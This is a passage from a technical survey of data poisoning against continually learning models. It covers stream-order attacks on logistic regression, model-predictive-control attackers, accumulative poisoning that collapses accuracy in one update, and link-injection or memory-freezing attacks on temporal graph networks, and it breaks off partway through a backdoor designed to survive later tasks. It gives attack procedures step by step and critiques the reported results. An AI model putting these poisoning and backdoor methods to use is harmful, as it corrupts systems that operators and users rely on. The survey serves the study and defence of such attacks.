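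The matrix $J_s$ holds the derivatives of the weights $w_{s+1}$ with respect to the weights $w_s$ one step earlier. Read from the right, the item changes the weights that follow it, each later update passes the change on, and the leftmost factor converts it into harm. For logistic regression, the factor for one update is

$$J_s=(1-\lambda\eta_s)I-\eta_s\,q_s(1-q_s)\,x_sx_s^\top,$$

where $q_s$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of item $s$. This factor plays the part of 0.95 in the film example. It shrinks the attacker's influence a little at every step, and it shrinks it most when the model is unsure about an item that resembles the false one. An attacker who starts from the end of the stream can reuse the products, which makes it cheap to compute the gradients for all items.

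The error rate has no useful gradient, so the attack uses the logistic loss on separate validation data. An attack that tries to raise this loss directly can get stuck at a constant classifier. Wang and Chaudhuri avoid this by flipping the validation labels and pushing the victim to fit the flipped labels.

The attacker must still choose positions. There are about $2\times10^{55}$ ways to pick 40 items from a stream of 400, so Wang and Chaudhuri tried three shortcuts:

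- The Incremental attack repeatedly finds the item with the largest gradient and changes it slightly, until it has changed $K$ different items or stops making progress.
- The Interval attack changes $K$ consecutive items. It tries many starting points and keeps the most harmful one.
- The Teach-and-Reinforce attack spends part of its budget on the first items in the stream, to teach the victim a wrong rule, and spreads the rest evenly over the remaining stream to keep the rule in place.

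The experiments tested the attacks on streams of 400 items from four sources: a synthetic mixture of two Gaussians, handwritten 1s and 7s, pictures of sandals and boots, and the Spambase collection of emails. The victim began with a classifier trained on separate clean data and scored above 90% when the stream was clean. Each result was an average over eight runs.

The learning rate was constant, proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ (slow decay), or proportional to $1/t$ (fast decay). The table shows the step sizes for the two image tasks and where the Incremental and Interval attacks made most of their changes.

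| Learning rate | Step for item 1 | Step for item 400 | Positions, harm at the end | Positions, harm over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.005 | 0.005 | End | Start, or spread out |
| Slow decay | 0.1 | 0.005 | End | Start, or spread out |
| Fast decay | 0.25 | 0.0006 | Start | Start |

With a constant learning rate, the attack positions match those in the film example. When the rate decays quickly, even an attacker who cares only about the final model attacks at the start, because later steps are too small to undo the damage. In the one-probability model, a step of $0.25/t$ would give the first of 400 items nearly 100 times the weight of the last.

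The Incremental and Interval attacks did the most damage to the final model, and Teach-and-Reinforce did the most over the whole stream. On every dataset except the synthetic one, these attacks clearly beat two simpler ones, one that computed poison for a fixed dataset and placed it at random positions, and one that flipped labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* describes models updated over time as more resistant to traditional poisoning. Attacks designed for a fixed dataset do lose strength on a stream, but an attacker who takes the order of the data into account regains it.

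All three attacks worked better with fast decay than with the other two learning rates. Wang and Chaudhuri think this is because the resulting model depends heavily on a few early items. They suggest averaging the weights over the second half of the stream, but did not test this. The finding applies to an attacker who is present when the decay begins. An attacker who arrives after thousands of clean items can hardly change the model, as with the running mean with a history of 200. Operators often restart the decay when they begin a new round of training, which would make the first items of that round valuable to an attacker again.

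### An attacker who can't see ahead

Few attackers know what data other people will submit in the future. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, call Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker "clairvoyant" and study one who sees only the items that have arrived so far. Their approach comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system such as an aircraft. The attacker is the controller, the victim's parameters $\theta_t$ are the state it steers, and the incoming data are an unpredictable disturbance.

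At each step a clean item $z_t$ arrives, drawn independently from a fixed distribution $P$. The attacker may replace it with $a_t$, and the victim updates to $\theta_{t+1}=f(\theta_t,a_t)$. The attacker wants to minimise the total

$$\sum_t\gamma^t\left[\lambda\,H(\theta_t)+M(z_t,a_t)\right].$$

$H$ measures how far the victim is from what the attacker wants, for example the distance to a chosen target model. $M$ is a penalty on the change that grows with the difference between $z_t$ and $a_t$. The factor $\gamma<1$ gives later steps less weight. The attacker can change any number of items, so the formulation describes someone who can intercept data between the source and the victim rather than an ordinary contributor.

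The attacker knows the victim's update rule and starting parameters but not $P$, so the method plans far ahead and commits to very little:

1. Estimate $P$ from the items seen so far.
2. Draw a plausible future of $h$ items from this estimate.
3. Find the sequence of $h$ changes with the lowest total cost for that future.
4. Make only the first change.
5. Wait for the next real item, update the estimate and plan again.

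Engineers call this model predictive control. Zhang and colleagues also tried a reinforcement-learning attacker that learns a rule from 1,000 items before the attack and then applies it without planning again.

Their theory limits how much the attacker loses by not knowing $P$. If $\hat P$ is the attacker's estimate, $V$ the total cost of the best plan based on it and $V^*$ the total cost of the best plan based on the true $P$, then

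$$V-V^*\le\frac{\gamma\,C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\|\hat P-P\|_1.$$

$C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost of a single step, and the last factor is the sum of the errors in the estimated probabilities. When the stream contains a finite number of different items, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of items observed, so an attacker needs four times as much data to halve it.

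The bound is very loose at realistic scales. The experiments use $\gamma=0.99$, for which the total cost cannot exceed $100\,C_{\max}$. The bound falls below that limit only if the errors in $\hat P$ add up to about 0.01 or less. The sample-size version of the theorem requires about 1.4 million observations to guarantee this with 95% confidence, even if the stream contains only 100 different items. The theorem does show that the attacker's disadvantage eventually vanishes, but the evidence that it is already small after a few hundred items comes only from the experiments.

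In a synthetic test, the victim tracked the centres of two clusters. The true centres were at −1 and +1, and the victim's estimates started at −2 and +2. The attacker tried to push the estimates out to −3 and +3. The table shows the attacker's total cost after 500 items.

| Attacker | Total cost |
| --- | --- |
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy: minimises the cost of the current step | 3,372 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
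| Planning 100 items ahead | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant: knows the whole stream | 1,256 |

The planning attacker did less than 1% worse than it would have if it had known the future, while the greedy attacker, which doesn't plan ahead, did far worse. The victim's learning rate was 0.01, so one false item moves an estimate at most 1% of the way toward that item. The shift persists, however, and for a simple average with this learning rate and discount, its total future effect is about 50 times its immediate effect. The greedy attacker considers only the immediate effect, which hardly seems worth the penalty for a large change.

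The planning attacker made large changes at first and then needed only small ones to hold the estimates in place. The same pattern appeared on real data. Zhang and colleagues ran ten tasks, five with logistic regression and five with clustering, on streams of 300 items. In several of them, the successful attacker's total cost was higher than the cost of doing nothing for about the first 50 items and became lower only later. The planning attacker matched the clairvoyant one in all seven tasks where it looked 80 items ahead. In the other three, computing time limited it to 20 items, and reinforcement learning did better.

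These results measure control over the model, since the targets were random parameter vectors and the costs don't translate into lost accuracy. They suggest that hiding future data gives little protection when the data keep coming from the same distribution. They are weaker evidence about a stream whose contents change, because an estimate based on old items would mislead the attacker.

### Preparing a sudden collapse

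An attacker who lowers accuracy gradually gives the operator time to notice. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang et al., 2021) describes an attack that keeps accuracy nearly normal for a long time and then destroys it in a single update.

Suppose the operator takes one training step with learning rate $\beta$ on a batch $S$. To a first approximation, the loss on validation data $S_{\text{val}}$ changes by

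$$-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(S_{\text{val}};\theta)^\top\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(S;\theta).$$

In a healthy model, the gradient on a training batch and the gradient on other data point in similar directions, so a step that helps on the batch also helps on the other data. The attacker looks for parameters at which these gradients point in opposite directions for one particular batch, called the trigger batch. Training on that batch then makes the model worse on all other data, even if the batch itself is clean.

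During a preparation phase, the attacker steers the model's parameters towards a point where the trigger batch does harm. The altered items in each batch should produce a gradient that moves the parameters in that direction. This gradient should also resemble that of the clean batch, to keep accuracy up. Unlike a backdoor, the attack needs no access to test inputs, because the collapse happens in training and affects all predictions.

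Pang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a standard image network trained for 40 passes over clean data. In their main result, accuracy fell from 82.09% to 27.66% in one step, after 1,000 preparatory steps. This was in a simulation of federated learning, in which participants compute gradients themselves and send them to a server. The attacker altered the gradients directly. The attack was much weaker when the attacker could only alter images.

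| What the attacker alters | Accuracy before the last batch | Accuracy after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images, last batch only | 83.4 | 80.5 |
| Images, preparation and last batch | 81.2 | 70.1 |
| Gradients, last batch only | 83.4 | 72.1 |
| Gradients, preparation only | 82.1 | 27.7 |

In the image rows, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to a tenth of its full range. Preparation still made the last batch about four times as harmful. A slightly larger drop of 12 points required raising the momentum of the victim's optimiser from 0.9 to 1.1 during preparation, which someone who only supplies data could not do.

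The attack can work when only a small share of the data is altered. If the attacker alters every image for two passes after 40 clean passes, the altered images make up 4.8% of all the data the model trains on. In another comparison, the final drop was 12.0 points when the attacker altered all images in each batch and 6.2 points when the attacker altered a tenth of them. But the attacker needs the model's current parameters at every step and has to know the trigger batch in advance, since each preparatory change depends on that batch. An attacker could meet the second condition by supplying the trigger batch.

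Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, repeated the image version and found a larger drop in accuracy. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.3% to 75.7% during preparation and then to 50.4% after the trigger batch. The attack was much less secret in this test, because accuracy fell so far during preparation and a single poisoned batch was enough to reach the operator's monitoring threshold. When the victim limited the size of each gradient, the trigger batch lowered accuracy by only 4.6 points.

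An attacker who can alter only images can still achieve some of the effect of altering gradients directly. In a gradient attack the attacker can send any vector, while a false image can produce only certain gradients. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) first choose a harmful gradient, such as one that reverses the direction of learning, and then search for an image and label that produce a similar gradient. They repeat this at every training step and add the resulting images to the batch.

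The attack by Bouaziz and colleagues lowered the accuracy of image networks to that of random guessing, in some cases with as little as 1% false data. Direct gradient attacks were more effective overall. The false images only had to be valid files with pixel values in the normal range, whereas Pang and colleagues kept each altered image close to a real one. The attacker also has to know the model's current weights at every step, so Bouaziz and colleagues present the result as a worst case.

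### Attacks that never stop

The ten false items in the film example eventually stop mattering under either update rule, but a steady supply of false items has a lasting effect. If a share $\epsilon$ of all copies are false Romance items, the average probability settles at $0.6\,(1-\epsilon)$ with either a fixed step or a running mean. Once more than one copy in six is false, this average stays below 0.5 however much clean data arrives.

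Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove a more general result of this kind for models that learn a sequence of tasks, each with its own dataset. They study methods that fit each new task while penalising movement away from the previous parameters. If the attacker poisons a constant share of the tasks and shifts the data in a consistent direction, then in some cases no such method can guarantee that the model approaches the right answer. The false shift looks just like a real change, so a model that ignored it would also ignore real changes.

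A linear regression model that discards suspicious updates can recover from false labels if the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks. The damage is guaranteed to vanish as clean tasks accumulate, even if the individual changes are huge. A model can also withstand frequent changes if they are limited in size and have no consistent direction.

Hu and Duan poisoned 10 of 100 tasks. On CIFAR-100, where they trained only the last layer of a network pretrained on images, accuracy under attack looked "deceptively stable". Accuracy was less stable for a smaller network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. A method that replays stored examples did better than one that only limits changes to the parameters, because the clean examples in its memory counteracted the poisoned task. The replay method did worse when the attacker frequently poisoned tasks with undirected noise.

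In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who sees the whole history of the model and controls each item with a fixed probability. The simplest model they study is the fixed-step average from the film example, with optional random noise as protection. They calculate an upper limit on the average long-run harm any such attacker can do, and extend it to linear classifiers. On three image collections with 1% to 5% false items, none of the attacks they tried exceeded the limit. A badly chosen learning rate or penalty on large weights left the classifier much more vulnerable, which agrees with Wang and Chaudhuri's findings on learning rates.

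Much weaker attackers can also do damage. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, flipped labels at random in a stream of network traffic from household devices and trained five tree-based classifiers on it. With 40% of labels flipped, the accuracy of one method, Leveraging Bagging, fell from 89.8% to 19.1%. Another, the Hoeffding Tree, stayed at 94.2%. This probably doesn't show robustness, because its accuracy, precision and recall exactly match those of a classifier that gives every item the majority label, and flipping 40% of the labels doesn't change which label is most common.

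Such systems often include a drift detector, which checks for signs that the world has changed and can reset the model in response. Nwokoye and colleagues point out that an attacker could set off false alarms. With Leveraging Bagging, one detector raised no alarms on clean data and 15 when 40% of the labels were false. With the Hoeffding Tree, it raised 13 alarms both on clean data and with 40% false labels, so alarms alone are poor evidence of an attack. A reset can itself help the attacker. In the film example, ten false copies barely change a running mean of 200 copies, but after a reset there would be no earlier copies to outweigh them.

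### From separate items to graphs

The film collections come closest to the setting of these studies. If ego-networks arrive one at a time, a GNN with parameters $\theta$ updates by the same kind of rule as a linear classifier, and the same chain of factors carries a false graph's influence forward. The importance of the learning rate, the difference between harming the final model and harming every model along the way, and the advantage of planning ahead should carry over in some form. Recovery times probably won't, because a GNN shares its parameters across shapes, so clean graphs of other shapes could speed up or slow down the recovery of the attacked shape.

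Items in a film stream aren't independent of one another, although the theory of Zhang and colleagues assumes they are. If the 12 identical graphs from one invented romance arrive together, for example, that single record lowers the fixed-step probability from 0.60 to 0.32. Counting false items would then greatly overstate the attacker's effort. Clean data arrives in clumps for the same reason, so the model would recover more erratically than the averages suggest.

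Changes to a graph are also discrete, whereas Wang and Chaudhuri's attacks move a feature slightly along its gradient, and the planning attacker of Zhang and colleagues relies on a solver for continuous variables. An attacker could instead score whole link flips, as Metattack does, but errors in those scores would affect every later update.

The biggest obstacle for accumulative poisoning may be that graphs limit the attacker to a small number of coarse changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values that the attacker can adjust by tiny amounts to fine-tune a gradient. An average IMDB-BINARY graph has only 190 pairs of people, and the attacker can only add or remove a whole link between each pair. The preparation phase might still work if the attacker could choose from many graphs in each batch, but none of these studies tried it.

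The analogy weakens further when the stream adds to one large graph. In all the attacks above, an item affects the model only by changing its parameters and is then gone, but a false node stays in the graph, keeps changing its neighbours' vectors and can acquire new neighbours. To plan ahead, an attacker would have to predict how the graph grows as well as how the parameters change, and the operator could not undo the damage by correcting the parameters alone.

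## Poisoning graphs whose links arrive over time

Wikipedia edits, emails within a company and payments between accounts form graphs that grow one link at a time. Each edge in a temporal graph is a triple $(u,v,t)$, where $t$ is the time at which the link between nodes $u$ and $v$ appeared. Film data could also take this form, with a dated link between two actors for each film they share.

Researchers usually test models for temporal graphs on link prediction, for example guessing which page a Wikipedia user will edit next. The known attacks mostly target this task rather than node or graph classification.

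### Snapshots, streams and node memory

A temporal GNN can receive its data as a series of snapshots, each a static graph, or as a stream of timed edges, which preserves the exact order and timing of events. Among the common test models, DySAT works on snapshots, while TGN, JODIE and TGAT work on streams.

TGN and JODIE keep a memory vector $s_u$ for every node, which summarises the node's past interactions. Lee, Lee and Shin (2023), in *Spear and Shield*, describe the version in TGN. When $u$ and $v$ interact at time $t$, the model assembles a message for $u$:

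$$m_u(t)=\left[\,s_u(t^-)\,\|\,s_v(t^-)\,\|\,\Phi(t-t_u^-)\,\|\,e_{uv}\right].$$

The message joins the memories of both nodes just before the interaction, an encoding $\Phi$ of the time since $u$'s last update, and any features $e_{uv}$ of the interaction, such as the text of an edit. The model then updates $u$'s memory:

$$s_u(t)=z\odot s_u(t^-)+(1-z)\odot n.$$

The vector $n$ is a candidate for the new memory, computed from the message and the old memory. The entries of the gate $z$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old memory remains. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. TGN updates the memory of $v$ in the same way. To predict a link, TGN combines each node's memory with those of its past neighbours and passes the two resulting vectors to a classifier.

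### Corrupting memories and corrupting weights

The weights of such a model determine how it builds messages, sets the gate and scores links. They change only during training, whereas the memories change with every interaction, even after training. A false link that arrives during training can alter the weights and so affect predictions for every node. One that arrives later doesn't change the weights, but it alters the memories of its two endpoints, which pass some of the change on to the nodes they interact with next.

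The two kinds of damage also need different repairs. An operator who finds the false links can repair the memories by deleting those links and running the remaining history through the model again, because the memories depend only on the weights and the history of interactions. Corrupted weights require more training. Without repair, a corrupted memory fades as the node has new interactions, but a node that never interacts again keeps it indefinitely.

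### T-SPEAR: inserting improbable links

T-SPEAR, an attack by Lee and colleagues, adds links to which a well-trained model would assign a low probability. The attacker sees all the data but doesn't know the victim's architecture or weights, so they first train a surrogate TGN that gives every possible link a probability.

The attack must satisfy four constraints that are meant to keep it unnoticed:

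- The number of false links is at most a share $p$ of the number of real ones.
- Their times follow the distribution of the real times.
- Both endpoints have taken part in one of the last 1,200 interactions.
- No node receives many more false links than the others.

The attacker goes through the stream in batches of 600 interactions and, with $p=0.3$, adds 180 false links to each batch. To choose them, the attacker computes the surrogate's score for every pair of nodes that were active in the previous batch. The attacker then pairs the nodes off so that each appears once and the total score is as low as possible, because simply choosing the 180 lowest-scoring pairs would put many false links on a few nodes. If one round gives fewer than 180 pairs, the attacker repeats the pairing, then keeps the 180 lowest-scoring pairs from all rounds.

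The tests used four datasets: Wikipedia edits, students' visits to online course units (MOOC), messages between students (UCI) and trust ratings among Bitcoin traders. For each real link, the victim ranked the true partner against 100 random alternatives. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average over all links of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Random guessing scores about 5 when the result is multiplied by 100.

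With $p=0.3$, the attack lowered TGN's score from 80.5 to 60.0 on Wikipedia, from 61.8 to 48.2 on MOOC, from 44.2 to 41.6 on UCI and from 48.3 to 45.2 on Bitcoin. Random links under the same four constraints lowered it to 66.0, 55.4, 42.5 and 48.0, so choosing links carefully adds six or seven points of damage on the first two datasets but at most three on the others. The budget is also large, allowing about 47,000 false edits on Wikipedia on top of 157,474 real ones. With $p=0.1$, TGN scored 71.0 on Wikipedia under the attack and 73.2 with random links, a gap about as large as the spread between runs.

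The same false links also harmed models unlike the surrogate. On MOOC, they lowered the scores of JODIE from 37.4 to 22.8, TGAT from 11.8 to 9.3 and DySAT from 18.4 to 14.3. The average relative drop across all models and datasets was 18.9%, compared with 14.7% for random links and 16.4% for the best simple rule, which links nodes with low PageRank (a measure of a node's importance). On Bitcoin, that rule harmed JODIE and TGAT more than T-SPEAR did.

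Lee and colleagues attribute T-SPEAR's greater effect on TGN and JODIE to their memories, which improbable links distort for a long time. The MOOC results support this only for TGN, where T-SPEAR beat random links by seven points, compared with one point for JODIE.

### LoReTTA: replacing influential links

In *LORETTA*, Pal, Bachina and colleagues (2025) object that T-SPEAR needs access to the whole dataset and a surrogate model that takes a lot of computation. Their attack, LoReTTA, needs only the training portion of the data and no surrogate. It first deletes influential links, then inserts a false link for each one deleted.

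They tried 16 rules for deciding which links to delete. Some score each link by its place in the graph accumulated up to that time, for instance by the degrees of its endpoints. Others are based on how rapidly the graph changes. The attacker computes a PageRank for temporal graphs, which counts only paths whose links occur in time order, and deletes links from the moments when the ranking changes most.

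To replace the removed links, the attacker samples times from the distribution of real link times and looks for pairs of nodes that were active around those times but have never interacted. The attacker also tracks how many links each node has lost, so that the inserted links restore the node's original count. If no valid pair remains, the attacker samples new times and continues.

The experiments tested the same four victim models on Wikipedia, MOOC, UCI and Enron, a set of emails among 184 employees. TGAT and DySAT ran out of memory on MOOC, which left 14 combinations of model and dataset. The perturbation rate was again 0.3, but it may not mean the same thing as it did for T-SPEAR. Pal and colleagues define the budget as insertions plus deletions, yet their procedure uses the whole budget on deletions and then inserts a link for each one. If the experiments followed that procedure, LoReTTA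 made twice as many changes as the budget allows.

LoReTTA's reported average degradation of 29.47% is the mean of four best-case figures, one per dataset: 42.0 for MOOC, 31.5 for Wikipedia, 28.8 for UCI and 15.6 for Enron. Three of the four match the largest fall in TGN's score in points, so the average isn't comparable with the 18.9% relative fall reported for T-SPEAR. The rule that deletes links by degree causes an average relative fall of about 49% across all 14 combinations.

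No single deletion rule was the most harmful in every case. Against TGN, the most harmful rule on Enron used degrees and cut the score from 27.9 to 12.3, while on Wikipedia it used changes in PageRank and cut the score from 80.5 to 54.1. An attacker who can't test the victim wouldn't know which rule to choose. The choice also matters more on some datasets than on others. When the attacker deleted links at random and replaced them in the usual way, TGN scored 17.4 on UCI, close to the 15.4 under the most harmful rule. On Enron, random deletion barely lowered the score, from 27.9 to 27.5.

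The inserted links don't always help the attacker. On Wikipedia, deleting links between pairs with few neighbours, without replacing them, lowered TGN's score to 49.0, further than any version of LoReTTA did. Pal and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia users form separate groups by subject, and that false links between groups encourage the model to generalise. On Enron, deletion alone raised TGN's score from 27.9 to between 41.0 and 53.8. It is strange for an attack to improve a model this much, which raises doubts about how well the clean model was trained, and so about the drops measured against its score.

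The attacker may not need access to much of the training data. One PageRank-based rule lowered TGN's score on Wikipedia to 57.2 with access to a fifth of the data and to 54.1 with access to all of it. More access sometimes made the attack weaker. With the degree-based rule, the score was 60.8 when the attacker had access to a fifth of the data and 67.1 with four fifths.

### Which parts of the data the attacker poisons

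Both groups split each dataset by time, using the first 70% of links for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% for testing. Lee and colleagues inserted false links into all three parts. Pal and colleagues poisoned only the training part and reran T-SPEAR under the same restriction.

This difference affects what the scores measure. The victim is tested only on real links, but false links in the test period still update the memories it uses for its predictions. The damage that Lee and colleagues report therefore comes from both corrupted weights and freshly corrupted memories. Their validation score, which is used to determine when training stops, also counts false links, so the chosen version of the model may be one that predicts false links well. If only the training part is poisoned, the harm can come only from the weights and any false history still in the memories when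 testing begins.

The table shows TGN's score with $p=0.3$.

| | Wikipedia | UCI | MOOC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean data | 80.5 | 44.2 | 61.8 |
| All parts poisoned, random links | 66.0 | 42.5 | 55.4 |
| All parts poisoned, T-SPEAR | 60.0 | 41.6 | 48.2 |
| Training part only, random links | 69.8 | 30.9 | 31.9 |
| Training part only, T-SPEAR | 69.8 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| Training part only, best LoReTTA rule | 54.1 | 15.4 | 19.8 |

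T-SPEAR has no advantage over random links when it can poison only the training part. Across all 14 combinations, T-SPEAR lowered the score by an average of about 24% and random links by about 25%. Perhaps improbable links mainly harm the memories and do little extra damage to the weights, which would fit Lee and colleagues' explanation of their results. But the finding comes from one rerun by a competing group, and a difference in implementation could also explain it.

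It is harder to explain why poisoning less of the data did much more damage on UCI and MOOC. A model trained and tested on equally noisy streams may learn to cope with the noise, while one trained on a noisy stream and tested on a clean one faces unfamiliar conditions. The clean scores may also provide a simpler explanation. On the three shared datasets, the two papers' clean scores agree to the last digit, including the spread between runs, so Pal and colleagues probably took theirs from the earlier paper. If their own clean models would have scored lower, part of the apparent damage is just a difference between laboratories.

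LoReTTA's lead over T-SPEAR in the rerun is large enough to hold despite these doubts, but the comparison is uneven because only LoReTTA can delete links.

### The High Impact Attack

The High Impact Attack also adds and deletes links before training. In *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults*, Jeon, Li and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has the complete training history but no access to the victim. The attacker sees nothing from the validation and test periods, but can use later events in the training period to decide how to change earlier links.

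The attack looks for nodes that are important now or likely to become so:

$$\text{Impact}(v)=0.5\,\Delta d_v+0.3\,C_B(v)+0.2\,d_v^{\text{intra}}.$$

Here $\Delta d_v$ is the recent growth in the node's number of links, $C_B(v)$ measures how many shortest paths between other nodes run through it, and $d_v^{\text{intra}}$ is the number of links it has within its own community. The attacker then uses a surrogate TGN to estimate link probabilities. The attacker deletes links to important nodes if their estimated probability is among the highest 15%, and inserts links whose probability is among the lowest 10% for unlinked pairs.

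At a perturbation rate of 0.3, deletion and insertion together lowered TGN's score on Wikipedia to 46.3. Deletion alone lowered it to 50.9, and insertion alone to 52.5. Applying both to randomly chosen nodes lowered it to 55.9, so most of the damage didn't depend on the impact score.

Across five datasets and four models, Jeon and colleagues report an average relative fall in score of 35.55% for the High Impact Attack, against 23.70% for T-SPEAR. That comparison is unreliable. Their T-SPEAR score for TGN on Wikipedia, 60.0, is the one that Lee and colleagues obtained by poisoning all three parts of the data, while the High Impact Attack poisons only the training part. In addition, six scores listed for JODIE on Reddit, including the clean one, are identical to those that Lee and colleagues published for JODIE on MOOC. This looks like a transcription error, so at least one row of the comparison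 probably contains results for the wrong dataset.

### MemFreezing: attacking the memories at test time

The three attacks above change a graph's existing history. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MemFreezing*, point out that an attacker who waits to see how a graph develops can't go back and attack at the best moment. Their attacker knows everything up to the present, including the model's weights and memories, but nothing about later links. The attack takes place at test time, so it is evasion rather than poisoning.

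New interactions soon erase most false information in a memory. Dai and colleagues therefore try to push memories into a state that hardly changes, so that they carry no up-to-date information. A memory would not change at all if every entry of the gate $z$ were 1. But for TGN trained on Wikipedia, the best memory the attacker could construct for a single node gave an average gate of only 0.64. If the gate were constant at 0.64, the old memory's direct weight would fall to about 1% after ten updates.

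A node stays frozen for much longer if its neighbours have similar memories, because their messages then keep confirming the state it is already in. The attack uses this in five steps:

1. Choose the nodes with the most links, and for each of them its two best-connected neighbours as support.
2. Update each group's memories repeatedly with messages from within the group until they settle. The result is the frozen state to aim for.
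3. Simulate future neighbours by adding noise to the memories of recent ones, and add some blank memories to represent newcomers.
4. Find memories that stay close to the frozen state after an update and also pull the simulated neighbours towards it.
5. Find a message that would give each chosen node such a memory, and deliver it through one link from a fake node. The fake link disappears after the attack.

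The table shows TGN's accuracy in predicting Wikipedia links when each attack targets 5% of the nodes. Each figure is an average over all predictions since the attack began. Without an attack, accuracy is 93%. The two comparison attacks were designed for static graphs.

| | At the attack | 25 steps later | 50 steps later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake-node attack of 2018 | 81 | 92 | 94 |
| TDGIA, another injection attack | 77 | 93 | 93 |
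| MemFreezing | 89 | 80 | 75 |

The older attacks do more harm at first, but their effect vanishes within 25 steps, while MemFreezing becomes more harmful with time. Under MemFreezing, cumulative average accuracy falls from 80% after 25 steps to 75% after 50, which implies an accuracy of about 70% in the second 25 steps if every step has the same number of predictions. The memories of nodes next to the targets also became more like the frozen state, with average similarity rising from 0.51 after one step to 0.88 after fifteen.

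The attack needs few links. On Wikipedia, 5% of the nodes means about 460 fake links, a hundredth of T-SPEAR's budget at $p=0.3$. But the attacker needs far more knowledge. The attack was weaker when Dai and colleagues designed it on a surrogate trained with less of the data. Accuracy after 50 steps was 84% instead of 75% with 80% of the data, and 87% with 60%. The attacker also has to choose the numerical features of each fake interaction. On Wikipedia these features describe the text of an edit, so a real attacker would have to write text that produces them. Dai and colleagues check only that the averages and spreads of the false messages lie within the normal range.

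JODIE was harder to disrupt on Wikipedia, where its accuracy fell from 87% to 76%. It reduces a memory's influence according to the time since its last update, which the attack cannot control.

### Recorded histories and live streams

The four attacks make different demands on someone who wants to harm a model that keeps learning.

| | When it acts | What the attacker sees | What the attacker changes |
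| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-SPEAR | Before training | The whole history, including the test period | Adds links between existing nodes |
| LoReTTA | Before training | The training period, or part of it | Deletes and adds links between existing nodes |
| High Impact Attack | Before training | The training period | Deletes and adds links between existing nodes |
| MemFreezing | At test time | Everything so far, plus weights and memories | Adds fake nodes with one link each |

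T-SPEAR would be the easiest of the three poisoning attacks to adapt to a live stream. It connects each false link to nodes that were active shortly before, which it chooses using their memories at that moment. Only the surrogate model and the distribution of times depend on later data, and an attacker could estimate both from past data. The planning attacker in the previous section lost little by using such estimates, though in much simpler models. The bigger obstacle is that the attacker would have to control the accounts of many existing users, because T-SPEAR spreads its false links across them.

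LoReTTA and the High Impact Attack also require deleting other people's links, which an ordinary contributor can't do. Both choose which links to delete by ranking links across the whole training period, so the attacker has to wait until it ends.

Film records would make the stealth constraints hard to satisfy. A false film with a cast of five adds ten links on the same date and gives each person four of them. The attacker therefore couldn't pair people off one by one as in T-SPEAR, or keep everyone's number of links unchanged as in LoReTTA. A successful attack on link prediction also wouldn't show that a genre classifier is vulnerable, because the classifier labels a whole graph.

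In all three poisoning experiments, the attacker finishes changing the data before the victim's only training run begins. MemFreezing acts on a live stream, and Dai and colleagues also tried repeating the attack at several moments, but the model's weights never change. None of the four papers tests an attacker who injects links while the operator is updating the weights. Frozen memories would then become part of the input for the next training step, so a test-time attack could turn into poisoning. Training might also adjust the gate and unfreeze the memories.

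## Whether the damage survives later training

A model that forgets old data can also forget poison, but continual learning protects whatever the model has learned, true or false.

The one-parameter model from earlier shows both effects. Suppose the clean data have the value 1 and an attacker has pushed $\theta$ up to 1.5. Ten clean training steps of size 0.1 reduce this excess of 0.5 to 0.17. If the operator adds a penalty $\tfrac12(\theta-1.5)^2$ for moving away from the old parameter, the combined loss is smallest at $\theta=1.25$, so half of the excess remains however long training lasts. If the operator then measures the penalty from 1.25 during the next task, the excess halves again, so the penalty slows the recovery but doesn't prevent it.

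Pal and colleagues expect rapid forgetting in temporal graphs, where old changes lose influence as new links arrive. But the models they attack are trained only once, so the experiments don't show how fast further training would undo the damage to the weights.

### A backdoor from the first of 35 tasks

In *BadGCL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether protecting a model against forgetting can also preserve a backdoor. They attacked a node classifier that learns a sequence of tasks, each with two new classes, so the 70 classes in the CoraFull dataset make 35 tasks. The attacker acts only during the first task and knows nothing about the later ones, which contain only clean data.

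The trigger is a small group of fake nodes that the attacker attaches to a target node. The attack has three phases:

1. Train the model on the clean first task and record the gradient $g_{\text{cl}}$ of the clean loss.
2. Freeze the model and optimise the trigger's features and links.
3. Fine-tune the model briefly on clean nodes together with triggered nodes that carry the attacker's label.

In the second phase, the attacker minimises

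$$\mathcal L_{\text{bd}}+\lambda_{\text{MI}}\mathcal L_{\text{MI}}+\lambda_{\text{prop}}\mathcal L_{\text{prop}}+\lambda_s\mathcal R_{\text{str}}.$$

The first term, $\mathcal L_{\text{bd}}$, is low when the model gives triggered nodes the attacker's label, and the final term keeps the density of the trigger's links near a chosen value. The two middle terms are meant to help the backdoor survive later training.

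The alignment term compares the gradient of the backdoor loss, $g_{\text{bd}}$, with clean gradients:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{MI}}=-\log\frac{\exp(q_0/\tau)}{\sum_{r=0}^{R}\exp(q_r/\tau)}.$$

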